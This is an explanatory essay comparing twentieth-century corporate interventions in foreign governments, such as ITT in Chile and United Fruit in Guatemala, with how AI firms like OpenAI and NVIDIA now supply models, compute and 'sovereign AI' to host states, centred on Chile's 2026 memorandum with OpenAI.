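# Lessons from corporate interventions abroad for globally deployed AI firms

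## What it means for a company to steer a foreign government

A company intervenes in foreign politics when it tries to decide who governs another country or what that country's government does. The best-known cases come from the extractive era, roughly 1890 to 1975, when fruit, oil, mining and communications companies held large fixed assets in weaker states, and some helped to choose or remove governments. AI firms now offer models and computing infrastructure to governments on several continents, which has revived an old worry that a foreign supplier might gain influence over a country's politics that voters never gave it.

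Chile provides a case from each period. In mid-1970 International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), an American conglomerate that owned Chile's telephone company, offered the CIA $1 million for the presidential campaign of Jorge Alessandri, a conservative running against the Marxist Salvador Allende. The CIA refused the money but advised ITT on how to pass funds itself, and at least $350,000 reached Allende's opponents, according to the Church Committee's *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a US Senate staff report. On 16 November 2026 Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a memorandum in San Francisco on using AI in public services and training civil servants, according to CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global*. OpenAI announced the partnership the next day.

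Nothing on the public record suggests that the memorandum resembles ITT's payments. ITT secretly tried to defeat a candidate. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed a non-binding pact. The opposition was attacking it within a day of the announcement. But a Chilean official who looked at ITT in July 1970 would also have found no public evidence of interference. Such an official needs a way to tell the two situations apart while they are still going on.

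### Host states, home states and the ways AI arrives

A host state is a country in which a foreign company operates or whose people use its services. A home state is the country where the company has its headquarters. The company must obey home-state law first because the courts there can reach its managers, money and machines. For both ITT and OpenAI the home state is the United States, and in both episodes the host state is Chile. On the day Lincolao signed in San Francisco, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over alleged safety failings in its models, according to GDA's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026), a reprint of an article in the Santiago daily El Mercurio.

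The phrase "or whose people use its services" is there because an AI firm can have many users in a country where it owns nothing. AI reaches a foreign country by several routes. The most physical is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. A state can buy chips, or a foreign firm can help to build a data centre there. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. Companies often sell such projects as sovereign AI, a term that properly means AI capacity a state controls itself; OpenAI used it for a partnership with the data-centre operator NEXTDC in Australia. Cloud companies rent out computing power over a network, so a ministry's software may run on machines in another country. Similarly, when a model is served over the internet, the user's request goes to a data centre and only the answer comes back. The model's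 trained parameters stay with the developer or its cloud partner. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run a copy locally without the developer. Most people use AI only through applications at work, at school or on a phone. OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT when it welcomed Singapore to its programme for education systems, and OpenAI's *Expanding our presence in Brazil* describes phone-based training for small businesses and a memorandum with the city of São Paulo.

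Several of these routes already exist in Chile, and OpenAI is involved in only some of them. Its memorandum mentions tools such as ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex. Chile's procurement agency is developing language-model tools with the University of Chile and UC Berkeley, funded by the American organization Schmidt Sciences, according to Marca Chile's *ChileCompra, University of Chile, and UC Berkeley expand collaboration* (2025). Chile also takes part in Latam-GPT, a regional model initiative that Costa Rica joined under an agreement described in Marcasur's *Costa Rica and Chile Establish AI Cooperation Under Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). Claims about "foreign AI" in the Chilean state should therefore specify the service and who runs it.

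### Steering and its neighbours

Leverage is something a company can give, withhold or threaten that a government cannot easily replace. A telephone network with one owner may well be leverage, but a discount on software that three rivals also sell is not, because the government can buy from a rival instead.

Steering is deliberate action by a company, its owner or its agents that changes who governs a host state or what its government decides, by means the public cannot see or the government cannot freely refuse. Either kind of means is enough, so secret payments to a willing politician count, and so does a public ultimatum over an essential service. Only the ultimatum requires leverage, so a search confined to leverage will miss cases like ITT's secret payments to Alessandri's campaign. Those payments should be called attempted steering, because the definition requires a change and Allende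 won in 1970.

Open lobbying, in which a company argues its case under its own name to officials who can say no, falls outside the definition. The line is harder to draw in practice because officials and companies also talk in private for ordinary reasons. OpenAI's representatives will attend monthly working meetings with Chile's science ministry, and the agreement provides for confidentiality, according to El Mostrador's *Acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI bajo la lupa* (2026). The public knows about the meetings but may not learn what is said in them. Such meetings count as open lobbying as long as someone outside them can find out what the company asked for. The Chilean opposition took the agreement to the Comptroller General, the office that audits the legality of government acts, and the Comptroller gave the ministry ten days to supply information about it, as CNN Chile reported.

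Ordinary commercial influence also changes what governments do. The first stage of OpenAI's work in Chile is free, and public bodies will pay for any specific projects they want later, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026). Civil servants who learned on ChatGPT will probably think of it when they have money to spend. Procurement officers should plan for this, but the ministry can still buy elsewhere, and Lincolao has said that any purchase would go through a tender. Commerce becomes steering when the supplier ties the service to a political decision and the state has no workable alternative. For example, a firm that raises its prices because chips cost more is doing ordinary business, but it is steering if it offers to cancel the increase once the ministry drops a bill and the ministry has no other supplier.

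A company steering a foreign government is hardest to distinguish from a home government using the company as its instrument. In 1970, influence ran in both directions between ITT and the US government. Before Chile's September vote, ITT pressed the CIA to take its $1 million, and the CIA declined. After the vote, the 40 Committee, the White House panel that approved covert operations, told the State Department to recruit American businesses to put economic pressure on Chile. A CIA official made the case to ITT on 29 September, but the Church Committee found in CIA documents that ITT took note and "did not actively respond". Even the earlier offer was not purely ITT's idea, since a CIA officer in Santiago had told the company in July that Alessandri could use the money. The distinction affects how a host state responds, because if the home government gives the orders, the dispute is with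 that government and fining the company will not end it.

OpenAI's memorandum also has government backing, though in a weaker sense. Constantin reported, and OpenAI itself announced, that the partnership has support from a US Commerce Department programme that helps American AI firms win deals abroad. This support is good evidence that Washington wants the sale, but not that Washington tells OpenAI what to ask of Chile.

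### Capacity, motive, act and effect

An accusation that a company steered a foreign government is easier to judge when split into four claims: that the company could do it (capacity), that it stood to gain (motive), that it did something (act), and that something changed as a result (effect). These are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

Capacity means leverage over the government or a hidden channel to influential people. A company's most conspicuous asset may not be what gives it capacity. ITT owned the telephones in Chile, but it put cash into the 1970 campaign and needed the CIA's advice on whom to trust with it. For OpenAI in Chile, the evidence so far mostly concerns what the firm lacks. The memorandum gives it no access to state databases, according to Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026), and commits nobody to investment, minimum purchases or infrastructure in Chile,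 according to GDA. The researcher Claudia López told Cooperativa that later contracts could concentrate citizens' information in a single supplier. Her warning about future capacity can be checked against those contracts, because the memorandum leaves the terms on data to them.

A motive should be specific enough to identify a particular decision and what it would cost or earn the firm. ITT's motive easily meets this standard, because Allende had said publicly that he would bring the telephone company under Chilean ownership. *ITT in Chile* puts the conglomerate's holdings in the country at around $200 million, with about 8,000 employees. ITT later valued the telephone company at $153 million, while the government valued it at $24 million, and the gap roughly indicates what a friendlier president was worth to ITT. OpenAI's known motive is much vaguer. GDA describes the agreement as a way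 into the Chilean state and a direct relationship with public bodies, universities and startups. Nearly every company that sells to governments wants the same, so this motive does little to distinguish firms that steer governments from those that don't.

The company's act is central to the case, and the kind of evidence matters most on this point. A denial is not enough to rule out an act that payments, internal messages or minutes could establish. The Harvard Crimson's *The Discreet Lies of ITT* recounts that Harold Geneen, ITT's chairman, testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that the company had taken no steps to block Allende's election. Two years later the Church Committee's staff, working from CIA documents and testimony, described how ITT's money had moved. It is also important to distinguish the $1 million ITT offered, which was never paid, from the roughly $350,000 it passed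 on, of which $250,000 went to Alessandri's campaign and $100,000 to the conservative National Party. In OpenAI's case the known acts are signing a memorandum, agreeing to regular meetings and offering a free first stage, all of which are ways of selling.

An effect is a change that would not have happened otherwise, and it is often impossible to isolate. In September 1970, Allende took 36.3 percent of the vote and Alessandri 34.9 percent. Because nobody had a majority, the Chilean Congress chose between them, and it elected Allende by 153 votes to 35. Treverton, a member of the Church Committee's staff, testified that US efforts to keep Allende from office had failed, so the intended effect did not occur. But if Alessandri had finished ahead, no one could have said which spending, if any, had changed the result. Other American companies had given his side about as much as ITT did, the CIA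 had spent between $800,000 and $1 million on the election, mostly on propaganda against Allende, and the CIA estimated that Cuba had put about $350,000 into Allende's campaign.

### Why one kind of evidence passes for another

A firm's capacity and motive to steer a government leave public traces, such as contracts, user numbers and annual reports. Firms keep the steering itself secret when they can. Its effects are visible but have many causes. An investigator will therefore usually have plenty of evidence of capacity and motive but very little of the act, and will be tempted to infer the act from them.

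Evidence that a company could influence a government is easily mistaken for evidence that it has done so. El Mostrador's *OpenAI en Chile* (2026), an opinion column on a Chilean news site, warns that the rush to modernise the state could give a corporation disproportionate influence over priorities that public decisions should set. That is a reasonable fear about capacity, but it does not establish that OpenAI has this influence or has used it, as a hurried reader might conclude. The figure of 900 million weekly users can be misread in the same way. It is a worldwide count of a product's users, and it does not show how many of them are in Chile or whether anyone has tampered with the answers they get.

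People can also treat a company's reputation as evidence of misconduct. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a winner of Chile's national prize for applied science, asked in El Mercurio whether the country wants to depend technologically on a company with so little ethics. A ministry choosing a supplier should take his question seriously, but the question has no bearing on whether the company has acted improperly in Chile.

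The 1973 coup against Allende is the standard example of confusing what a company did with what its actions caused. ITT and the US government both passed money to people associated with El Mercurio, and that funding continued after Allende took office. A CIA memorandum later concluded that El Mercurio and other media outlets the agency supported had played an important part in setting the stage for the coup. The evidence is weaker than the popular claim that ITT funded the coup suggests. The CIA wrote the memorandum to renew one of its own projects, so it had a reason to rate the project highly, and the conclusion concerned outlets the CIA supported, not ITT's contribution. The Church Committee found no evidence of direct covert US involvement in the coup itself, although it stressed that the US government had sought a coup in 1970 and stayed in contact with officers who were plotting one.

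A company can also benefit from a government's decision without having steered it. Suppose that in two years most Chilean ministries use ChatGPT. OpenAI would have gained, but the government might have bought the product without any steering. Chile already had an AI plan with 177 actions across 14 ministries when OpenAI arrived, as Constantin noted, and its science minister openly wants access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. To show that OpenAI steered the government, an accuser would have to find a decision that officials were about to make differently and what changed their minds.

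A lack of evidence has to be interpreted just as carefully. In 1970 it meant only that nobody with the power to demand documents had yet done so. Chile's Comptroller has now asked for them, and a full reply, and eventually the minutes of the monthly meetings, would be better evidence than any assurance from OpenAI or accusation from the opposition.

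## What the extractive-era cases had in common

Proof of a company's secret acts usually comes too late to help the host state, so it is useful to know which conditions make such acts possible. The cases of six companies that intervened in foreign politics between the 1890s and the 1970s suggest what those conditions are. The companies were in quite different businesses. Two were in bananas, and the others were in debt collection, oil, copper and telephones.

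### Six companies that intervened

The San Domingo Improvement Company of New York held the Dominican state's debt. In the 1890s it lent to President Ulises Heureaux and took control of the customs house to secure repayment, according to *San Domingo Improvement Company*, an encyclopedia entry. Import duties, the state's main income, now passed through the company. An assassin shot Heureaux, the company's chief local ally, in July 1899, but the company kept its position because US officials supported it. They pressed the next government to buy it out for $4.5 million, almost a year's revenue, according to an article from Bentley University. The Dominicans agreed to a buyout in June 1904, according to the Country Studies series, and in 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt pushed the company aside and put American officials in charge of the customs houses. The company's power came mostly from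 loan contracts, so it needed secrecy and a friendly press less than the later companies did.

Samuel Zemurray, a banana importer from New Orleans, acted against his own government's policy. His Cuyamel Fruit Company had land and tax exemptions in Honduras, but it was one of several fruit companies there and did not dominate the economy or its transport. In January 1911 the United States and Honduras signed a treaty under which New York bankers would refinance the Honduran debt and an American-approved collector would run the customs. The treaty threatened Zemurray's exemptions. He had already paid for a ship, weapons and mercenaries for Manuel Bonilla, an exiled former president, although US agents were watching him in New Orleans. Bonilla's men took ports on the north coast, the Honduran Congress rejected the treaty, and President Miguel Dávila stepped down. Bonilla became president in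 1912 and rewarded Zemurray with new concessions. (A concession is a contract in which a state grants a company exclusive rights over land, a resource or a service, usually for decades.) The United States accepted the new government despite losing the treaty.

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, in which the British government held most of the shares, had the concession for Iran's oil, the country's largest industry. Its refinery at Abadan became the biggest in the world. The company also monopolised the transport facilities, so when Iran's parliament authorised a concession for Standard Oil in 1921, the American company had to agree to share it. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* describes how the British secured local allies early on by giving chiefs of the Bakhtiari tribe 3 percent of the shares in a subsidiary, and by giving Shaikh Khazal, who controlled the land around Abadan,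 cash and a £10,000 loan. In 1950, 80 percent of the company's unskilled workers had no company housing, according to UNC Press' *The Oil Issue in Iran* (2023). The company also refused to let Iranian officials audit its accounts, so the government could not check what it was owed.

Iran nationalised the company in 1951, and Britain responded with an economic boycott. In August 1953 a coup overthrew Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh. *The Collapse Narrative* (2019) concludes that the coup would not have been possible without the CIA and British intelligence. The company's role is less certain. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) reports that the company met Kermit Roosevelt, the CIA officer who managed the coup in Iran, and that he later alleged it had proposed the initial plan. Outsiders had to wait decades for the documents. In 2000 the National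 Security Archive, an American research group, published material on the CIA's secret history of the coup, and in June 2017 the State Department released a new volume of records on the period (covered at the time by the Middle East magazine Jadaliyya).

United Fruit was Guatemala's largest landowner. It also controlled the main railway and the pier at Puerto Barrios, on which other exporters depended. President Jacobo Árbenz's 1952 land reform took much of the company's uncultivated land and offered compensation at the low value the company had declared for tax. By then United Fruit was employing Edward Bernays, an American pioneer of public relations, who arranged company-paid trips for US reporters and supplied the press with material on communism in Guatemala. It is hard to say how much his work mattered, because many American officials and editors were already alarmed about communism.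 The company also had connections in government. Dube and colleagues name Thomas Dudley Cabot, who at different times ran United Fruit and held a senior State Department post, and his brother John, who handled Latin American affairs at the department while the CIA was planning a coup. The CIA worked in secret and found a local leader, the exiled officer Carlos Castillo Armas. Árbenz resigned in June 1954 when his army would not fight for him, and Castillo Armas eventually returned the company's assets. But within days of the resignation, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit under antitrust law, which strongly suggests that the company was not directing US policy.

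Union Minière, a Belgian company, mined copper in Katanga, the richest province of the Congo, and ran much of the province's electricity supply. Its taxes were among the state's largest sources of revenue. The Congo became independent on 30 June 1960. Eleven days later Moïse Tshombe, a provincial politician, declared Katanga a separate state, and Union Minière began paying its taxes to him. This gave the company leverage, because the money sustained Tshombe's government and deprived the central government of revenue. Belgium supplied troops and officers, and Katanga ran a publicity office in New York to win over Americans. Dube and colleagues point out that the Belgian minister who helped plan a secret operation against Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba was the nephew of a Union Minière administrator. Lumumba's enemies killed him in Katanga in January 1961 and hid his death for nearly a month.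 The family tie shows how the company could reach the planners, but does not show that it took part in the killing.

ITT had run Chile's telephones since 1927 under a fifty-year concession, according to EBSCO's *ITT Actions Cause Suspicion of Involvement in a Chilean Coup*. The network was essential, though copper earned far more of the country's foreign exchange. ITT's chairman, Harold Geneen, had worried about losing other properties since Fidel Castro took the company's Cuban telephone network and President Eisenhower did little about it. John McCone, a former CIA director who sat on ITT's board, told Geneen about the secret American campaign against Allende in 1964. ITT knew things about US policy that Chilean voters did not, and its payments to people associated with El Mercurio gave it a possible way to reach those voters.

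The Church Committee traced how ITT's money reached Allende's opponents in 1970. The money for the National Party went through a channel that used two of the CIA's paid contacts in Chile. According to CIA documents, the agency's station chief told the US ambassador that the CIA was advising ITT on funding Alessandri, but not that it was also helping ITT fund the National Party, so even the US official responsible for relations with Chile was only partly informed. The US government had been more cautious in 1964, when American businessmen in Chile offered $1.5 million to keep Allende out of office. The White House panel on covert action refused the offer because it considered such arrangements neither secure nor honourable.

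Exposure hurt ITT in Chile. After its dealings became public in 1972, Allende announced that he would ask Congress to nationalise the telephone company, and Time's *ITT's Big Conglomerate of Troubles* found that no Chilean congressman would still defend ITT. The full story remained hard to establish. A CIA (1973) cable describes McCone and an ITT public relations executive giving US senators inconsistent accounts, a day apart, of what the company's $1 million offer was for.

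Historians dispute whether firms or governments led these interventions.

### Companies that lost their assets without a coup

All six companies had something valuable to lose in the host state, and most of them ran something it needed. We cannot tell from these cases whether either fact predicts intervention, because all six companies intervened. Suppose that fifty companies each owned a country's main railway and that five of them backed coups. Someone who studied only those five would find a railway every time, even though the other forty-five owners had left the government alone. To learn which conditions matter, researchers also need to study companies with the same assets and grievances in countries where no coup followed.

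Mexico is the best-known example. On 18 March 1938 President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated the American and British oil companies after they resisted a court ruling on wages. The companies had wells, refineries, tankers and access to foreign buyers, and they organised a boycott of Mexican oil. General Saturnino Cedillo rebelled that May, but the army stayed loyal to Cárdenas. The US government pressed for compensation but accepted that Mexico had the right to expropriate. With a world war approaching, President Franklin Roosevelt cared more about having a friendly neighbour than about getting the companies their property back. In 1942 the two governments agreed that Mexico would pay the American companies about $24 million.

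Union Minière in 1960 and in 1967 is a closer comparison, because the company, the country and the mines were the same. At the start of 1967 President Joseph-Désiré Mobutu, whom Western governments supported, took over the company's Congolese operations. Union Minière tried to block copper sales and then negotiated. A mercenary mutiny that summer failed, and Mobutu remained in power for another thirty years. In 1960 the company could pay a rival government protected by Belgian troops, but by 1967 no such government existed and Belgium preferred a settlement with Mobutu.

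| Case | What the company controlled | Local allies | Home government | Outcome for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominican Republic, 1890s–1905 | Debt, customs revenue | President Heureaux, until 1899 | Backed it, then replaced it | Bought out |
| Honduras, 1911 | Banana land | Exiled ex-president with an armed force | Opposed, then accepted the result | New concessions |
| Iran, 1953 | Oil, refinery, transport | Tribal chiefs early on; royalist officers in 1953 | Britain, later also the US, acted | Shared the oil with others |
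| Guatemala, 1954 | Land, railway, pier | Exiled officer | Organised the coup | Recovered its assets |
| Katanga, 1960 | Copper, taxes, electricity | Breakaway government | Sent troops and officers | Kept the mines until 1967 |
| Chile, 1970 | Telephones | Conservative candidate and party | Opposed Allende, advised ITT | Its candidate lost |
| Mexico, 1938 | Oil, refineries, tankers | None strong enough | Accepted expropriation, sought payment | Compensation |
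| Congo, 1967 | Copper, taxes, electricity | None strong enough | Sought a settlement | Compensation |

The companies in the last two rows had as much infrastructure as most of the others, but they lacked a local ally who could take or hold power and a home government willing to help such an ally. Owning fixed assets may even have weakened them. According to the theory of the obsolescing bargain, an investor's bargaining power falls once its money is sunk in the host state. These eight hand-picked cases cannot settle the matter, and they leave out any company that steered a government and was never found out, so secrecy may have been more effective than the known cases suggest.

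### What share prices and trade figures add

Two groups of economists have looked for the gains from covert intervention in larger datasets. Dube and colleagues asked whether shares in companies that had lost property abroad moved when officials secretly approved a coup. They studied Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, Cuba and Chile. In each country, the CIA had tried to change the government, planning documents had since become public, and the government had taken property from a publicly traded company. They found 22 secret decisions, such as Eisenhower's approval of the Iran coup on 11 July 1953. They counted a decision to cancel a plan as bad news for the company.

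A company's exposure is the value of its seized assets divided by its earlier stock market value. Its abnormal return after a decision is the part of its shares' gain that general market movements do not explain. A company that had lost everything it owned would have had an estimated abnormal return of 9.4 percent on average within four days of a favourable decision, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The companies studied had lost much less. United Fruit's exposure in Guatemala was 14.8 percent, and the estimate there for a fully exposed company was 16.5 percent, so the implied gain for United Fruit was about 2.4 percent (0.148 × 16.5).

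The result holds up fairly well. Share prices showed no trend before the decisions, and shifting the dates by 5 to 40 days in either direction made the effect disappear. The effect rose to 12.5 percent when the sample included only days on which the New York Times had no article naming both the country and its leader, which makes public news an unlikely explanation. But the four-day effect was clear only in Guatemala and Iran. It was large but imprecise in the Congo, and indistinguishable from zero in Chile and Cuba. The paper suggests that traders may have already known about the plans against Castro or did not expect them to succeed.

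The study shows that companies stood to gain from coups and that secret information probably reached people who traded on it, but it does not identify those people or establish whether economic interests decided US policy. Its figures also suggest that the size of a company's loss is a poor guide to its conduct. ITT's exposure in Chile was about 4 percent, while Anaconda, an American copper company, had an exposure of about 67 percent. Yet ITT is the company whose payments the Senate documented in detail. Anaconda may have been among the other American companies that gave money to Allende's opponents, but an official who ranked suspects by exposure in 1970 would have put ITT near the bottom.

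Dube and colleagues estimate that in the four successful coups, roughly three-quarters of the gain to shareholders came from the secret approvals and a quarter from the coup itself. The estimate assumes that nothing else connected with the coup affected share prices. They also write that companies always got their property back after a successful coup, but that overstates what happened in Iran. A company that helps bring down a government may still have to share the proceeds with its home state's allies. Anglo-Iranian could not return as the sole operator and had to join a consortium in which American interests took a major share, as The Mossadegh Project's *Divvying Up the Loot* describes.

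*Commercial Imperialism?* (Berger, Easterly and colleagues, 2013) studied trade after CIA interventions. For 166 countries between 1947 and 1989, it marked each year in which the CIA had installed the country's leader or was covertly helping the leader stay in power. Chile, for example, is marked from 1964 to 1988, except in 1971 and 1972, when Allende governed. Fifty-one countries had at least one marked year. The paper then compared each country's imports from the United States, relative to its GDP, in marked and unmarked years, allowing for worldwide changes from year to year and for differences in income, trade costs, Soviet interventions and changes of leader.

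Imports from the United States were about 34 percent higher in the marked years (the estimate is 0.293 on a logarithmic scale). Total imports did not change, so American goods were replacing those of other countries, and exports to the United States did not clearly rise. The increase was greatest for goods that American firms were relatively poor at producing, whereas cheaper trade should have favoured the goods they made best. It was close to zero where the government's share of the economy was smallest, which suggests that the new or protected governments were buying American products themselves. Extra American aid and loans could explain at most 16 percent of the rise.

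This is stronger evidence about effect than about motive. Berger and colleagues think it most likely that American exporters lobbied Washington for these sales, but they do not observe the lobbying. When they looked only at year-to-year changes, the estimate fell to 0.085 and was no longer statistically significant at the usual levels, though they argue that this approach understates the effect because interventions start and end partway through a year. The data also include only successful interventions, so Angola counts as zero throughout because the rebels the CIA supported never took power. Even so, the study broadens the question of motive, because it suggests that a company that owned nothing in a country could profit from a change of government there if the new government bought its products.

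### The enabling conditions

The cases and the two studies point to seven conditions. No single condition is enough, and only the fourth and fifth clearly separate the interventions from the Mexican and later Congolese cases.

1. Threatened stake: a specific decision by the host state would cost the company a lot, or a different government would bring it large sales. This establishes a motive. It is weak evidence by itself, because the oil companies in Mexico had a motive too.

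2. Weight in the host economy: the company provides revenue, exports or jobs that the government could not replace in time to avoid a crisis. Union Minière and Anglo-Iranian met this condition, but Zemurray and ITT managed without it.

3. Control of infrastructure: other people's work depends on something that the company runs and nobody else could quickly replace, such as a customs house, a railway or a telephone network.

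4. Local allies: people inside the country, or exiles from it, want what the company wants and have a realistic chance of taking or keeping power. They may be officers, politicians, newspaper owners or a breakaway province.

5. Home-state backing: the company's own government helps it, or at least does not stop it. Zemurray succeeded against Washington's wishes, so a lack of backing lowers the risk without removing it. Past backing is also a poor guide to the present, since Washington treated offers of company money differently in 1964 and 1970.

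6. Control of information: the company shapes what voters or officials believe, as Bernays tried to do for United Fruit, or knows important things that the host government cannot check, as Anglo-Iranian did with its accounts.

7. Secrecy: the company can pay, promise or threaten through channels that the host state's auditors, courts and journalists cannot see. ITT's allies in the Chilean Congress deserted it once its dealings came out, which suggests how much the company had depended on concealment.

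## Comparing land, mines and concessions with models, data and infrastructure

The oil companies in Mexico in 1938 and Union Minière in 1967 each held a country's most valuable assets and lost them when its government seized them. AI firms hold different kinds of assets, many of them outside the countries that use them. The table compares the two kinds of asset in typical cases. The speeds are rough estimates, and a contract can change most of the entries.

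| What the company holds | Where it lies | Can the host seize it? | What the company loses by leaving | How fast it can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plantation | Host state | Yes | Land, crops and buildings | Weeks, by laying off workers or leaving fruit unpicked |
| Mine or oil field | Host state | Yes, but the host then needs engineers and foreign buyers | Most of what it spent there | Weeks or months, by halting output or blocking sales |
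| Railway, pier or telephone network | Host state | Yes, and local staff can often keep it running | The network and its income | Hours or days |
| Concession | In a contract | The host can cancel it but may owe compensation | Future profits | Years, by suing |
| Data centre | Host state | Yes, but the host then needs chips, updates and specialist staff | The building and any equipment it cannot remove | Minutes for software it controls remotely, months or years for the rest |
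| Model served from abroad | Home state or a third country | No, the host can only block it | Local sales | Minutes |
| Data stored with a foreign provider | Wherever the provider's servers are | Only the copies on local machines | The customer's fees | Minutes, by closing the account |
| Open-weight model | On any machine with a copy | It can simply keep its copy | Very little | It cannot recall copies, only withhold later versions |

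The extractive companies could do a lot of damage, but only slowly and by giving up something large. A firm that serves a model from abroad can act within minutes and gives up only its sales in that country, so it has less to lose by carrying out an ultimatum. However, the table doesn't show that withdrawing a service to punish one government would alarm the firm's customers in every other country, and an AI firm may have customers in most countries.

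### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the American economist Raymond Vernon explained why owning a mine could weaken a company. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes his theory, the obsolescing bargain, as the best-known model of relations between multinationals and host governments.

Before it invests, a company can choose among several countries. The host state wants its capital, skills and foreign buyers, and nobody knows yet whether the mine will be profitable, so the company gets generous terms. Once it builds the mine, it cannot move that investment elsewhere. If the mine does well, the risk that justified the terms is gone, and they start to look too generous. Local people have also learned to run parts of the business. The government asks for higher taxes and more local managers, and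 eventually perhaps for ownership. The company accepts much of this because it would lose more by leaving its assets behind.

Suppose a mine costs $100 million to build and then earns $20 million a year above its running costs. The company will build it only if it expects to keep enough of the $20 million a year to recover its $100 million and make a profit. Once the mine exists, the $100 million is spent whether the company stays or leaves, so it does better by staying even if the government takes $19 million of the $20 million. The government may still hold back if it can't run the mine or sell the copper alone, or if it wants other investors to come later.

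A lack of local skills often seriously constrained host states. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI industry with American and British oil companies in the twentieth-century Middle East. It reports that producing countries still depended on foreign expertise after nationalising their oil, partly because local workers had mostly learned to operate particular vendors' machinery while engineering and research stayed abroad. A state could therefore formally win Vernon's bargain and still need the company.

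### Who becomes the hostage

A government that nationalised a foreign chatbot company's local business would get an office lease and some laptops, but the model's parameters would still be in a data centre in another country. The developer may have spent billions training the model, but that spending was meant to serve every country, so no single host can use it as leverage. The host can still tax the firm's sales, fine it, refuse to buy from it or block it. These powers are substantial in a large market but fairly weak in a small one.

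A data centre is more like a mine, because someone has sunk money into it in the host state and the government can seize it by force. But a seized mine can produce the same copper for decades, while a seized data centre will fall behind as newer chips come out. It may stop working even sooner if the supplier withholds parts, software updates and technicians. The host therefore has less leverage every year, which gives it a reason to bargain early.

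It also matters who made the investment. Yew and colleagues say that in these projects companies usually provide computing infrastructure in exchange for countries opening up their land and resources, often with more electricity generation. If the state has paid for the power plant, the building and the chips, it is the host that cannot get its money back.

Vernon's argument can then apply in reverse. When a ministry first considers an AI service, it can choose among suppliers, who will offer it good terms, as OpenAI did in Chile by making the first stage free. Over the next few years, the ministry trains its staff on the product and rewrites its software around it, and schools teach with it. By then the ministry has made investments of its own that it would lose by leaving.

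The cost of switching limits the supplier's extra power, however. Suppose changing supplier would cost the ministry $30 million in retraining and new software, and the ministry plans five years ahead. It will pay up to $6 million a year more than a rival charges ($30 million divided by five), but beyond that it should leave. If switching costs only $3 million, the limit falls to $600,000 a year. Similarly, if the supplier wants a political favour instead of money, the government can refuse any favour that would hurt it more than switching would.

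The best counter-argument to the reversed bargain is that switching may stay easy. Rival models take requests in ordinary language and do many of the same jobs, so a civil servant who drafts letters with one can probably learn another in an afternoon. Unlike Chile in 1970, which could not simply copy its telephone network, a ministry can run its own copy of an open-weight model. The developer cannot withdraw that copy, which further limits what a supplier can demand.

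This argument is strong for chat assistants but weaker for systems built on one company's cloud or chips. Yew and colleagues give the example of NVIDIA, the dominant supplier of AI chips, which also makes NeMo, a set of tools for building and adapting models. NeMo is open source, but organisations need a licence to run it in production, and licences start at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, a state with 1,000 chips would owe $4.5 million a year. A government that uses an open-weight model to avoid relying on the model's developer can still depend on whoever supplies the chips and tools.

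Training programmes may have a similar effect. The same paper reports that NVIDIA has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, that OpenAI has brought a version of ChatGPT for education to Estonia, and that Elon Musk's AI company has agreed to put its chatbot Grok into El Salvador's public schools. These figures and announcements show how many people may learn a particular product, but not whether they would find it hard to switch. A developer who learned general programming in an NVIDIA course can use that skill elsewhere, but one who learned only NVIDIA's tools is closer to the oil workers who could run one vendor's machines.

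The host state's position probably weakens over time where an AI service is built into its records, payments or case-handling software, but probably not where officials use the service only as a writing tool. A country can use AI in both ways, so a single verdict on its "dependence on AI" would be misleading. An official would need to measure how hard it would be to switch away from each service.

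### Partnership, formulas and sovereignty for sale

Governments buy "sovereign AI" partly to escape this problem. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that every country needs sovereign AI and should own the production of its own intelligence. By the end of 2025 the company was working on sovereign AI projects with more than ten governments, including India, Denmark, Thailand and Japan. Yew and colleagues read NVIDIA's blog posts on the subject from 2019 to December 2025, along with sales material from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and several model developers. They conclude that companies have turned sovereignty into a product, which lets them define it on their own terms.

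The first parallel is Aramco, which was American-owned when it developed Saudi Arabia's oil. Aramco called its business the "Arabian-American Partnership". It hired historians and political scientists to write about the kingdom, and its researchers supplied material that supported the monarchy's claims to land. The king also wanted the communications and transport that the company could provide. The monarchy therefore benefited from the partnership, but workers had a different experience of it. In 1953 Aramco broadcast a speech at its Dhahran camp telling them to work for the country's progress and threatening anyone who spread dissension. When a company and a government call each other partners, other people in the country may have no say in the partnership.

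Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that officials in Britain's technology department call their work with AI vendors "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they mean to develop the tools further instead of using them off the shelf. That may be a fair description, but the choice of word can matter because procurement usually comes with tenders and published contracts, and a collaboration may not.

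The second parallel is with Anglo-Iranian's royalty formulas. The company and the Iranian government had repeated crises over production, labour and profits, and the company often responded with a formula for calculating what it owed. These formulas made compromise possible, but they also narrowed the argument from whether a British company should control the oil to how to calculate a royalty.

Yew and colleagues see something similar in sovereign clouds, the services that American cloud companies sell in Europe with a promise to keep data within the EU. The technical terms cover where the data is stored and how the provider encrypts it, but the provider still runs the service and can cut it off. France's digital minister complained of "sovereignty-washing" at a cloud summit in 2025. The criticism is fair but can go too far, because if the customer alone holds the encryption keys, the provider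 cannot read the stored data, which is a useful protection even though it doesn't keep the service running.

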